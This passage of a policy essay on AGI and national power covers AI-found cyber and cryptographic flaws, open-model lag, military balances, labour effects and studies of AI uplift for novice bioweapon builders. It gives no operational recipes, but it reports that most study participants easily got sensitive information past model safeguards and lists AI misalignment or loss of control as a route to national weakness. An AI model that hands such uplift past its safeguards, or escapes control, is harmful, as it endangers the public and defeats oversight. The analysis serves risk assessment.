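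Taken literally, Warner's statement would describe something close to a wonder weapon. Later accounts were more modest. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours during tests that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that nobody claimed a real system had been compromised. According to Tom's Hardware, the quotation went viral after The Economist reported it, and the journalist who wrote the report then had to explain that Mythos had not "hacked the NSA". The test was authorised, paired Mythos with other tools and took place under very specific simulated conditions.

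The two accounts disagree about the most important fact, which is whether Mythos got into the systems or only found places where someone might get in. One is a general's briefing as retold by a senator, and the other comes from a single anonymous official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The anonymous account is probably safer to rely on because it is more detailed and more cautious.

Even the cautious version is remarkable, because these computers are among the best defended in the world. But the test was much easier than a first strike would be. The systems' owners cooperated, so the testers didn't have to break in from outside and stay hidden for months. Nobody has said that Mythos could have disabled all of the systems at the same time. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that systems which excel in controlled environments often fail badly against a real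 opponent, and that opponents develop countermeasures.

It is also doubtful that Mythos gave its owner a unique advantage. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The experts had a reason to play down the difference, since they wanted the government to lift an order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had responded by switching those models off for everyone, including people defending networks. By early September, however, OpenAI had announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities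 at first, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This gives the experts' claim some support, since a second American company had a model in roughly the same class within three months of Warner's remark.

The evidence on adoption better supports the wonder weapon argument. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report that the NSA was already using the model for attacks, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Anthropic had been labelled a supply chain risk only a few months earlier. If the report is right, an intelligence agency can start using a new model within months, even during a political quarrel with its maker, though an entire army would surely take longer.

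Defenders have also been hurrying. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Two months later, so many new flaws were being disclosed that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought that work to patch the internet had accelerated out of public view and that the strain on emergency responders was a sign that the system was working. Each repaired flaw leaves one fewer for a first strike to use, but repairs take time and the list of known flaws is still growing quickly.

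### A flaw that everyone shares

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Most of the world relies on the same few methods, so a weakness in one of them is the closest real equivalent to the shared flaw described in the table.

AI began to find such weaknesses in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two results by researchers using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

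The December findings were more serious. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use today. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

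Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said they had promptly told the government, that the public faced no immediate threat, and that the flaws did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They named no algorithm and, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, kept their methods secret.

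This episode is the best evidence so far that AI can produce a sudden capability with military uses. Little more than four months passed between the publication of attacks with no practical effect and a government warning about cryptography in everyday use. A state that found these weaknesses alone and stayed silent might have been able to read its rivals' secrets for years. Such a state may exist, since the public knows only about discoveries that somebody chose to reveal.

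Being able to read an enemy's messages is a huge advantage, but it isn't a wonder weapon because it doesn't disable the enemy's forces. The Allies read much of Germany's radio traffic in the Second World War and still had to fight their way to Berlin. Two companies independently made discoveries of this kind, which suggests that the ability is hard to monopolise. It would be very useful to know how many months apart the discoveries were, but the companies are withholding the exact dates.

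Luckily for defenders, governments' worries about quantum computers had already led to replacement standards. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted after the July results, thought AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, with the world already moving to new methods, unless it breaks those too. The move will take a while, though. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more skill and money than most organisations, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and they had planned to take several years longer.

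### How long a lead would last

Anyone, including any state, can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the time open models take to match closed ones gives a rough upper limit on how long a publicly released capability stays exclusive. Barry measured this delay for cyber ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best open model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch publicised the result in October in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

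The lag is shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026) calculated in December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The two analyses use different tests, so the difference between their results may not mean that cyber skills spread especially slowly.

A lead of six or seven months is short in military planning. If an armed force needs ten months to study its enemy's networks, prepare an attack and gain enough confidence to launch it, a model as good as the one it started with would be available for anyone to download three or four months before the attack was ready. The enemy could use that model to repair its defences. If the preparation takes only three months, the attacker still has a few months in which to act. A temporary lead can be enough, because a strike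 that really did disarm the enemy would take only a day.

The true lead could be longer than Epoch's figure because companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. The models that found the cryptographic flaws, for example, were unreleased. Computing power also matters, because a rival that downloads an equally good model but has a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies. Mitre's example depends on having a million programmers.

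It could also be shorter, because a rival state doesn't have to wait for an open model if its own companies have better private ones or its spies can steal one. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, highlighted the joint statement's reminder that "American labs are not the only research labs".

In RAND's video about the testimony, Mitre's advice to the government included looking for potential pathways to a wonder weapon and having plans ready in case China gets ahead. Planning for a Chinese lead seems sensible however long such leads last. Looking for a wonder weapon is harder to judge, because a country with a lead of about half a year is under pressure to use it quickly, and a rival that notices the search may attack first.

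## Slower shifts in military, economic and political power

Mitre and Predd's second problem, the systemic shift, is about slower changes in what makes a country powerful, such as those that involve retraining an army or reorganising an economy. A six-month lead is far too short for either, though it might be long enough to launch a surprise attack.

A systemic shift in power can happen even when rivals have equally good AI, because the advantage goes to the countries that use it most widely and sensibly. A wonder weapon, by contrast, helps whoever has it first. Suppose the United States and China both got AGI in the same month. If China's armed forces used it in every unit within three years, while America's spent ten years debating what to use it for, the military balance would shift a long way toward China even if neither country invented a decisive weapon. Governments have more time to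 respond to this kind of change, but they may also take longer to notice it.

### Why inventing something first is not enough

Mitre cited *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, for the claim that adoption matters more than invention. Horowitz's theory uses two factors to explain which countries adopt a military innovation and who gains from it. The first is the money required, which depends on the cost of each unit and whether a civilian market helps to pay for the technology. The second is how far armed forces have to change their training, career paths and ideas about how to win. Such changes are hardest for old organisations that have a fixed idea of their main task and rarely experiment.

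If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich countries adopt it and stay ahead. If it is cheap but requires major changes in how organisations work, newer and more flexible organisations can overtake established ones. Horowitz's example is suicide bombing, which young terrorist groups took up more readily than older groups with settled methods. If an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few countries adopt it, and early adopters can keep their advantage for a long time.

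The aircraft carrier is a good test case for this. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. That same year, it gave control of naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain full control until 1939. British admirals mostly saw aircraft as support for battleships. A British mission taught Japan's naval airmen in the early 1920s, and Japan later grouped its carriers into a single striking force, using six of them to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941. The United States had also practised massed carrier strikes between the wars, and it could afford to launch more than a dozen large carriers during the war, which Japan could not match.

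So the inventor gained least, and strength depended on organisation in 1941 and on money in 1945. This fits the theory well, but it is a fairly easy test because carriers were among the cases Horowitz used to develop the theory.

The US Army's "Pentomic" reorganisation of the 1950s, which broke divisions into small battle groups meant to survive on a nuclear battlefield, fits Horowitz's theory less well. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, the battle groups were too small for prolonged combat, and their command posts were too fragmented to direct moving units. The change took nearly a decade and left the army less ready for the wars it actually faced. The army was willing to reorganise but guessed wrong about the future. Horowitz's theory explains who is able to change, but it is less helpful for judging whether the change is a good idea. An army that reorganised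 around AGI too early could make the same mistake.

Companies pay the high cost of training leading AI models, and an army can download an open-weight model for free. But the army still has to pay for chips to run the model and drones or other machines for the model to control. Organisational change is probably the harder part of adopting AI for most armed forces. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, used autonomous drones as a case study and identified eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon has called for.

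### Three military balances

Mitre told the senators that AGI could upset three "building blocks" of military competition: hiders against finders, precision against mass, and centralised against decentralised command. Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026) give the most thorough treatment of all three in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, and add a fourth, cyber attack against cyber defence. They asked how war would change if AI meant that human brainpower was no longer scarce.

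AI helps finders because it can combine satellite pictures, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than any human analyst. American planners have hoped for decades to see everything on the battlefield, but RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) argued that this hope was fading and that technologies of misdirection were gaining. AI can help hiders too. The newer study describes "fog of war machines", which ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains would be AI systems that direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and sometimes reveal real forces to confuse the enemy.

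In a made-up example, an army hides 20 real missile launchers among 980 decoys. The enemy's AI correctly identifies 95 percent of the real launchers and mistakes 5 percent of the decoys for real ones. It therefore reports 19 launchers and 49 decoys as targets, so only 28 percent of its targets are real. If a better AI is right 99 percent of the time about both launchers and decoys, about two thirds of its targets are real. How well decoys work depends on whose AI is improving faster and whether a decoy costs less than the missile wasted on it.

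Burdette and colleagues lean towards hiders having the advantage. One reason they give is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a finder doesn't need a perfect solution and can often do very well with an approximate one. Their better argument is that even a superintelligence can't analyse information it doesn't have. But a finder can buy more sensors, so the balance will also depend on things that have little to do with AI, such as the price of satellites.

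The study favors mass over precision. For decades the United States has preferred a small number of superb, expensive weapons. An uncrewed aircraft needs no life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. According to ScienceBlog, the study estimates that a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20.

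The study tests the value of numbers with the Lanchester square law, a model of combat from the First World War. In this model, each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of enemy aircraft shooting at it. A force's strength is then its quality multiplied by the *square* of its size. Take 300 superb fighters that are each nine times as deadly as a drone, against 950 drones:

- Fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000
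- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 left. In general, a side with three times the numbers offsets an opponent's ninefold advantage in quality. At the study's prices, three drones cost about 64 percent as much as one J-20, so the side that chose numbers over quality could win while spending less.

The ninefold figure comes from 1945, when the German Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang and the Americans still won. The researchers think this is about the largest quality advantage anyone can expect against a sophisticated enemy. Germany was also desperately short of fuel and trained pilots by then, so the American win is weaker evidence that numbers can outweigh quality than the ratio suggests.

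The larger difficulty is that squaring the numbers is right only if all the aircraft on each side can fire at once. In a series of duels, strength would rise only in proportion to numbers, so cancelling a ninefold advantage would take nine times as many drones, which would cost nearly twice as much as the fighters. An air force with good AI and long-range missiles would try hard to make the battle more like a series of duels. Cheap drones also have trouble crossing an ocean, which matters a great deal in a war over Taiwan.

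Armies have less need to choose between precision and mass than they once did. Horowitz coined the phrase "precise mass" for cheap attack drones that are as accurate as expensive cruise missiles used to be. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments worry about the wrong AI. When a system costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one costing millions, how cheaply AI lets an army do damage matters most, and this may not require a frontier model or large data centre. Defenders are also turning to AI. In November 2025, NATO held a live-fire demonstration in Poland of Merops, an AI-powered system for shooting down drones. If interceptors get cheap enough, the drones will lose much of their advantage.

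The third balance is between centralized and decentralized command. Burdette and colleagues think that mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them, will survive because headquarters and people at the front each know things the other doesn't. Better AI can make both smarter, but it doesn't give either one the other's information. They therefore don't expect a single AI commander to direct a whole war from headquarters, or thousands of machines to make their own decisions at the front.

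This is convincing as long as communications are poor. If every unit could send everything it saw to headquarters at once, there would be much less reason to leave decisions at the front. But an enemy will try to prevent that. CNAS (2021), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that China and Russia were centralising and automating their own command systems while planning to disrupt everyone else's. If America disrupts their systems too, centralisation could prove a serious weakness. The outcome matters a good deal to the Chinese military, which RAND (2026) reports treats the integration of AI as central to its goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century.

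Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects AGI to push war beyond the speed of human thought, so that the intent a commander states in advance matters more than ever. This would be mission command with machines as the subordinates, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether all of mission command's principles would still apply. A good lieutenant understands what the general would have wanted in a situation that nobody foresaw, and it is not obvious that a machine will. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) adds that AI changes staff work as well as speeding it up. Staff officers used to collect and interpret information step by step, and machines now do much of that thinking, so people may hold the authority to decide without having done the work that used to inform the decision.

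These arguments imply that the US military should look for ways of using AI that favour mass, deception and mission command. Mass and deception go against American habits, since the Pentagon likes expensive weapons and has tended to treat deception as an afterthought. According to ScienceBlog, the study concludes that the advantage might go to the side that best carries out the transition, regardless of who has the best algorithms. This conclusion is very close to Horowitz's theory.

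### Jobs, taxes and wealth

Armed forces depend on an economy that pays for them and a public that supports them, so AGI could shift power by changing either one, even if it didn't change any weapons.

AI would shift power most directly through jobs. Taxes on labour provide two thirds of US federal revenue (Wenger 2026, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*). If AI does the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and the government has to find another way to pay for pensions and the military.

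How bad this gets depends on growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an institute at Anthropic, models three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. Workers' share of all income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed.

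The extreme path would be a disaster for many families, but it would not necessarily bankrupt the government. If labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, total labour income stays the same if the economy grows by a third, which takes just over two years at 15 percent a year. The danger is greatest if jobs disappear before the growth arrives, or if the owners of AI can move their profits abroad.

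Wealth may also become very concentrated. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares roughly $3.3 billion in US government investment in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion in private American investment in AI in 2024. The figures cover different things, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. The companies that build AGI could know more about it than the officials who are supposed to regulate them, and have more money to spend on getting their way.

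The concentration of power among countries is a separate danger. RAND has introduced the idea of a "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead in AGI compounds into lasting dominance. This would fall between a systemic shift and a wonder weapon, since it would work through the economy but still reward whoever got there first. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND modelling study, gives the idea some support. In its model, economies where AI agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce had a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more by 2045 over economies that used AI only as a tool. Partial adoption brought much smaller gains. If that is right, a country that automated nearly all of its research could grow much faster than a more cautious one. However, the result depends on the model's assumptions about research, and nobody has observed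 an economy like this.

### Pressure on democratic institutions

Democracies could find these shifts harder to manage than their rivals, because they need the consent of the people who lose out. A democratic government facing mass unemployment has to raise new taxes from powerful companies while angry voters decide whether it stays in office. AI could also make propaganda cheaper and more persuasive. RAND's *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* recommends that governments weigh productivity gains against the risk of polarisation and the need to protect privacy and democratic processes. It also says that even the best analysis can give only a limited picture of how AI will affect the labour market.

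Governments have usually needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which has given ordinary people some power over them. A state that got its revenue from a few AI companies and replaced its soldiers with machines would need its citizens much less. Elections and courts might survive this, but they would no longer be supported by the government's dependence on its citizens. Authoritarian governments also have to worry about large numbers of unemployed graduates, but they can suppress complaints more easily.

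RAND used its Day After AGI games to study how people would handle an economic crisis of this kind. The report by Sytsma and three co-authors covers 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, that used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. The researchers conclude that this disruption could overwhelm existing safety nets and outpace every tool the government now has.

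The conclusion about tools is more useful than the warnings about speed. American unemployment insurance, for example, usually pays for at most 26 weeks, on the assumption that people will find similar work. It would fail if similar work no longer existed, and officials can see that without knowing how likely the crisis is. The warnings about speed are much weaker evidence because the crisis was part of the scenario, as in RAND's other games.

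### What the labour market showed in 2026

In employment data, the clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but found no fall in total headcount. One would expect this pattern if firms were hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff.

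Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. In Canada, the hiring of young people fell even in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, perhaps a weak economy, must explain at least part of the decline there. It could also explain part of the other declines.

Productivity data give little support to the idea that AI is rapidly replacing workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the previous two years. If companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale and producing as much as before, the growth rate should be rising.

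Labour's share of income is more worrying. According to the International Business Times, employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of America's gross domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (Korinek and colleagues start from 60 percent, so they must be using a broader measure.) The pessimists predict a record low, but the share can also fall because profits are high for other reasons.

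So far the figures are much closer to the model's modest path than to its extreme one. They are less reassuring about the future, because they mostly reflect AI that firms already knew how to use. American adults seem to expect something in between. Their median answers in a survey by Korinek and colleagues matched the middle path, in which AI raises GDP by 8 percent by 2030 and cognitive employment falls by 4 percent.

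### A marathon of adoption, or a contest over AGI

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that if adoption decides who benefits from AI, the United States may be preparing for the wrong contest. The paper recommends preparing for an "AI diffusion marathon" instead of the sprint that many people in Washington picture, which ends within a few years when the first country gets AGI. Most of the paper explains how the United States could spread AI through its economy and government.

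The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has provided much of the theory behind such views. *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a podcast episode from the Economic Innovation Group, summarises his argument that being first matters less than people think, and that countries benefit more from developing general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and spreading them through their whole economies. By this standard China may be weaker than it looks. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading technologies than most commentators believe.

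*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the United States is betting on transformative gains from frontier AI, while China prefers narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products. The difference may be partly a matter of necessity. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese companies have worse chips and far less capital, so they have had to compete through clever engineering.

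Mitre has moved towards this view as well. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races with China. Only one is the race to innovate, and two others are to integrate AI into the economy and into national security organisations. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) defines the prize in the marathon as net benefit, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopted AI everywhere and then suffered a series of disasters could lose to one that adopted it a little more slowly and kept it working.

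CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) starts from the other end. It supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how Washington or Beijing would gain or lose power as a result. It names five mechanisms:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. influence over the world's information
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. political effects that follow from the rest

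Having AGI can weaken a country through the fourth mechanism, and could do so through the fifth, for instance if job losses severely divided a society. The two accounts are framed differently, but both deny that AGI would automatically bring dominance. CNAS says a state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this would sometimes not work. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes much the same point and sets out six theories of how a lead in AI might produce profit or military victory.

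They differ over how much the date of AGI matters. CNAS separately considers a period in which one country has AGI and the other does not. In the marathon view, that period is only a small part of a long competition. The disagreement depends on whether AGI would speed up its own adoption. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but an AGI could itself plan a company's reorganisation, write the new software and train the staff. If it did this well, the country that got it first would also pull ahead in adoption, and the distinction between a sprint and a marathon would mostly disappear.

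The importance of a lead also depends on how fast economies grow. If two economies are on the same path and one is a year behind, at 2 percent growth it is always about 2 percent smaller. At the 15 percent growth of the extreme scenario, it is 13 percent smaller, which is a real difference in power. But even at that rate, a lag of three months, roughly the gap between the best open-weight and closed models in December 2026, would make it only about 3 percent smaller. So being first matters a lot only if growth is explosive and the lead is also long, or if the lead keeps getting longer.

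The marathon view would gain support if firms using six-month-old models did nearly as well as firms using the newest ones, and if productivity differences between countries followed how widely people used AI. It would gain more support if China, with weaker models, got larger gains in manufacturing than the United States did. It would be evidence that reaching AGI first matters if the gap between the leading companies' private models and everyone else's widened, and there were signs that the newest models had cut the time a large organisation needs to reorganise from years to months.

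CNAS's framework is harder to prove wrong because it allows AGI to make a country stronger or weaker through any of five mechanisms. Evidence can still show which of them are operating. The 2026 figures on output per hour show little sign of the first yet. The decline in young people's hiring could be an early case of the fifth, if AI is the cause.

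## Nonexperts helped to build weapons of mass destruction

The third problem is that AGI could help nonexperts build weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a systemic shift, which happens only if whole armies and economies adopt AI, this requires only one person who wants to kill a great many others and a capable model to act as what Mitre called a "malicious mentor". In RAND's collection on the AGI race, Fearon argued that AGI could democratise such weapons.

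Anyone can already find facts in books and through search engines. A mentor also works out which facts a particular student needs, spots the student's mistakes and answers follow-up questions. This may help a beginner far more than access to many more papers would.

The problem may well arrive before AGI. A model that taught one dangerous subject very well would be a serious threat even if it were bad at most other work and fell far short of Mitre and Predd's definition of AGI. In cyberspace, the problem has partly arrived already. Mitre's example of a weapon was malware, which is code, so an AI that can explain it can often write it too. RAND's researchers found in 2026 that AI agents had made offensive hacking feasible for novices. Biological weapons are harder to make because somebody has to do physical work in a laboratory, but a biological attack could kill the most people. The best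 studies of uplift, the added ability a person gains from an AI system, are also about biology.

### Information, skill, materials and intent

Mitre acknowledged that building a weapon of mass destruction takes more than knowing how. An attacker needs information, meaning anything that someone could write down. The attacker also needs practical skill, such as steady hands and the judgment to see why an experiment failed, and materials, including equipment and a place to work unnoticed. Intent determines how many people try.

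AI mainly helps with information, but it can affect the other barriers too. A model that suggests why an experiment failed, based on a photograph, supplies some of the judgment. Mitre also expected advances in AI agents to lower the barriers to carrying out a plan, because agents could do certain tasks for the attacker.

If the information, skill and materials barriers are independent, an attempt's chance of success is the product of the chances of getting past each one. The table uses invented numbers to show how the chance of success changes if an AI removes the information barrier completely.

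| Situation | Information | Skill | Materials | Successes per 100 attempts | With a perfect mentor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Information is easy to find | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Information is scarce | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Information is scarce and materials are tightly controlled | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

The mentor raises the danger by only 11 percent in the first row but by a factor of 20 in the second and third. Even after that increase, 10,000 attempts in the third row would produce only one success. Measuring how much AI helps with information is therefore of little use for estimating the danger unless one also knows how strong the other barriers are.

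Real barriers are not fully independent, which can make the danger grow faster. If the mentor also doubled the chance of getting past the skill barrier, the second row would show 2 successes per 100 attempts. If twice as many people then tried because the project looked feasible, there would be 4 successes instead of 1.

The barriers also depend on who the attacker is. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme has to be deterred because it mostly can't be blocked.

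### From planning exercises to virology tests

RAND ran one of the first serious uplift studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams played attackers planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others also with one of two AI models. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, each team of three spent up to 80 hours on its plan, and judges scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. Teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

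The study had only 15 teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the finding as conclusive. DailyAI reported that Mouton also cautioned that later models might close the knowledge gap that the tested models could not.

A year later, models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions within their own specialties about why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong, according to METR (2026). People had expected troubleshooting to be a skill that experts learn only by experience.

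But the test, the Virology Capabilities Test, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a newer model, describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Testing a model on its own also can't measure uplift, because no person is using the model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps biology novices. Its 57 participants tried to solve difficult problems on a computer, some with only the internet and some also with several leading models from the first half of 2025. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Four of the tests also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three.

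*Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay on the study, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17 percent. Seventeen percent is still poor, though the marking was strict. On several tests, a correct answer meant picking out every true statement from a list of four to ten. The comparison with experts is weaker than it sounds, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, so the result depends heavily on who they were.

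The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help. So the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have, and people who were better at using AI might have gained more. Almost 90 percent of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### A trial with 153 novices

The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for a trial in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that together resemble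 the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial tested the models' capabilities without the safety filters their makers usually apply.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished all three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. At growing cells, the easiest core task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

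Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helped modestly, but the data are also compatible with it slightly lowering the chance of success or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concluded with some confidence that AI had no large effect, and called for a larger sample to measure the effect more precisely.

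So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a real difference. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

Participants in the trial had some advantages over an attacker, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find materials or join the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could spend a year. They also could not study the tasks at home, and their only training was safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI.

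Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This makes sense because hands-on skills such as sterile technique are much easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

### What an older model's failure shows about a newer one

Researchers disagreed about what the null result meant. Some took it as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) compared the two explanations by reanalyzing the participants' notebooks and conversations. The reanalysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

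In one task, participants had to choose the right ingredients and method at a computer before doing any work by hand. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the correct ones, but only 12 then succeeded in the laboratory. This made it look as if nearly four in five of those 56 had failed for lack of practical skill.

According to the notebooks, many people requested several ingredients, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right ingredients and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate at the practical step could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well at that step, about 25 would have succeeded, roughly twice as many as did.

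That is a generous assumption, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable in the laboratory. It covers only one of the core tasks. But the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the worst mistakes. The researchers expect a trial with newer models to find greater uplift.

Positive results therefore apply to later models better than null results do. If an older model helped novices, a newer and better one will probably help them at least as much, unless its maker blocks the request. But if the older model failed to help, the reason may be an error that its successor doesn't make. A null result can show that the danger was small at the time, but it can't set an upper limit on the danger from later models.

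The result is still useful because it shows which failures better advice might not fix. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. A newer model might diagnose some of their mistakes, but it can't do the lab work for them. Still, quoting the trial's headline result as a finding about AI in December 2026 would be a worse mistake than discarding the trial because its models are old. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and companies had released better models by the time the paper came out the following February. Careful trials will always have this delay, so governments will often have to decide before the best evidence about current models exists.

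### Whether laboratory skill is still the main barrier

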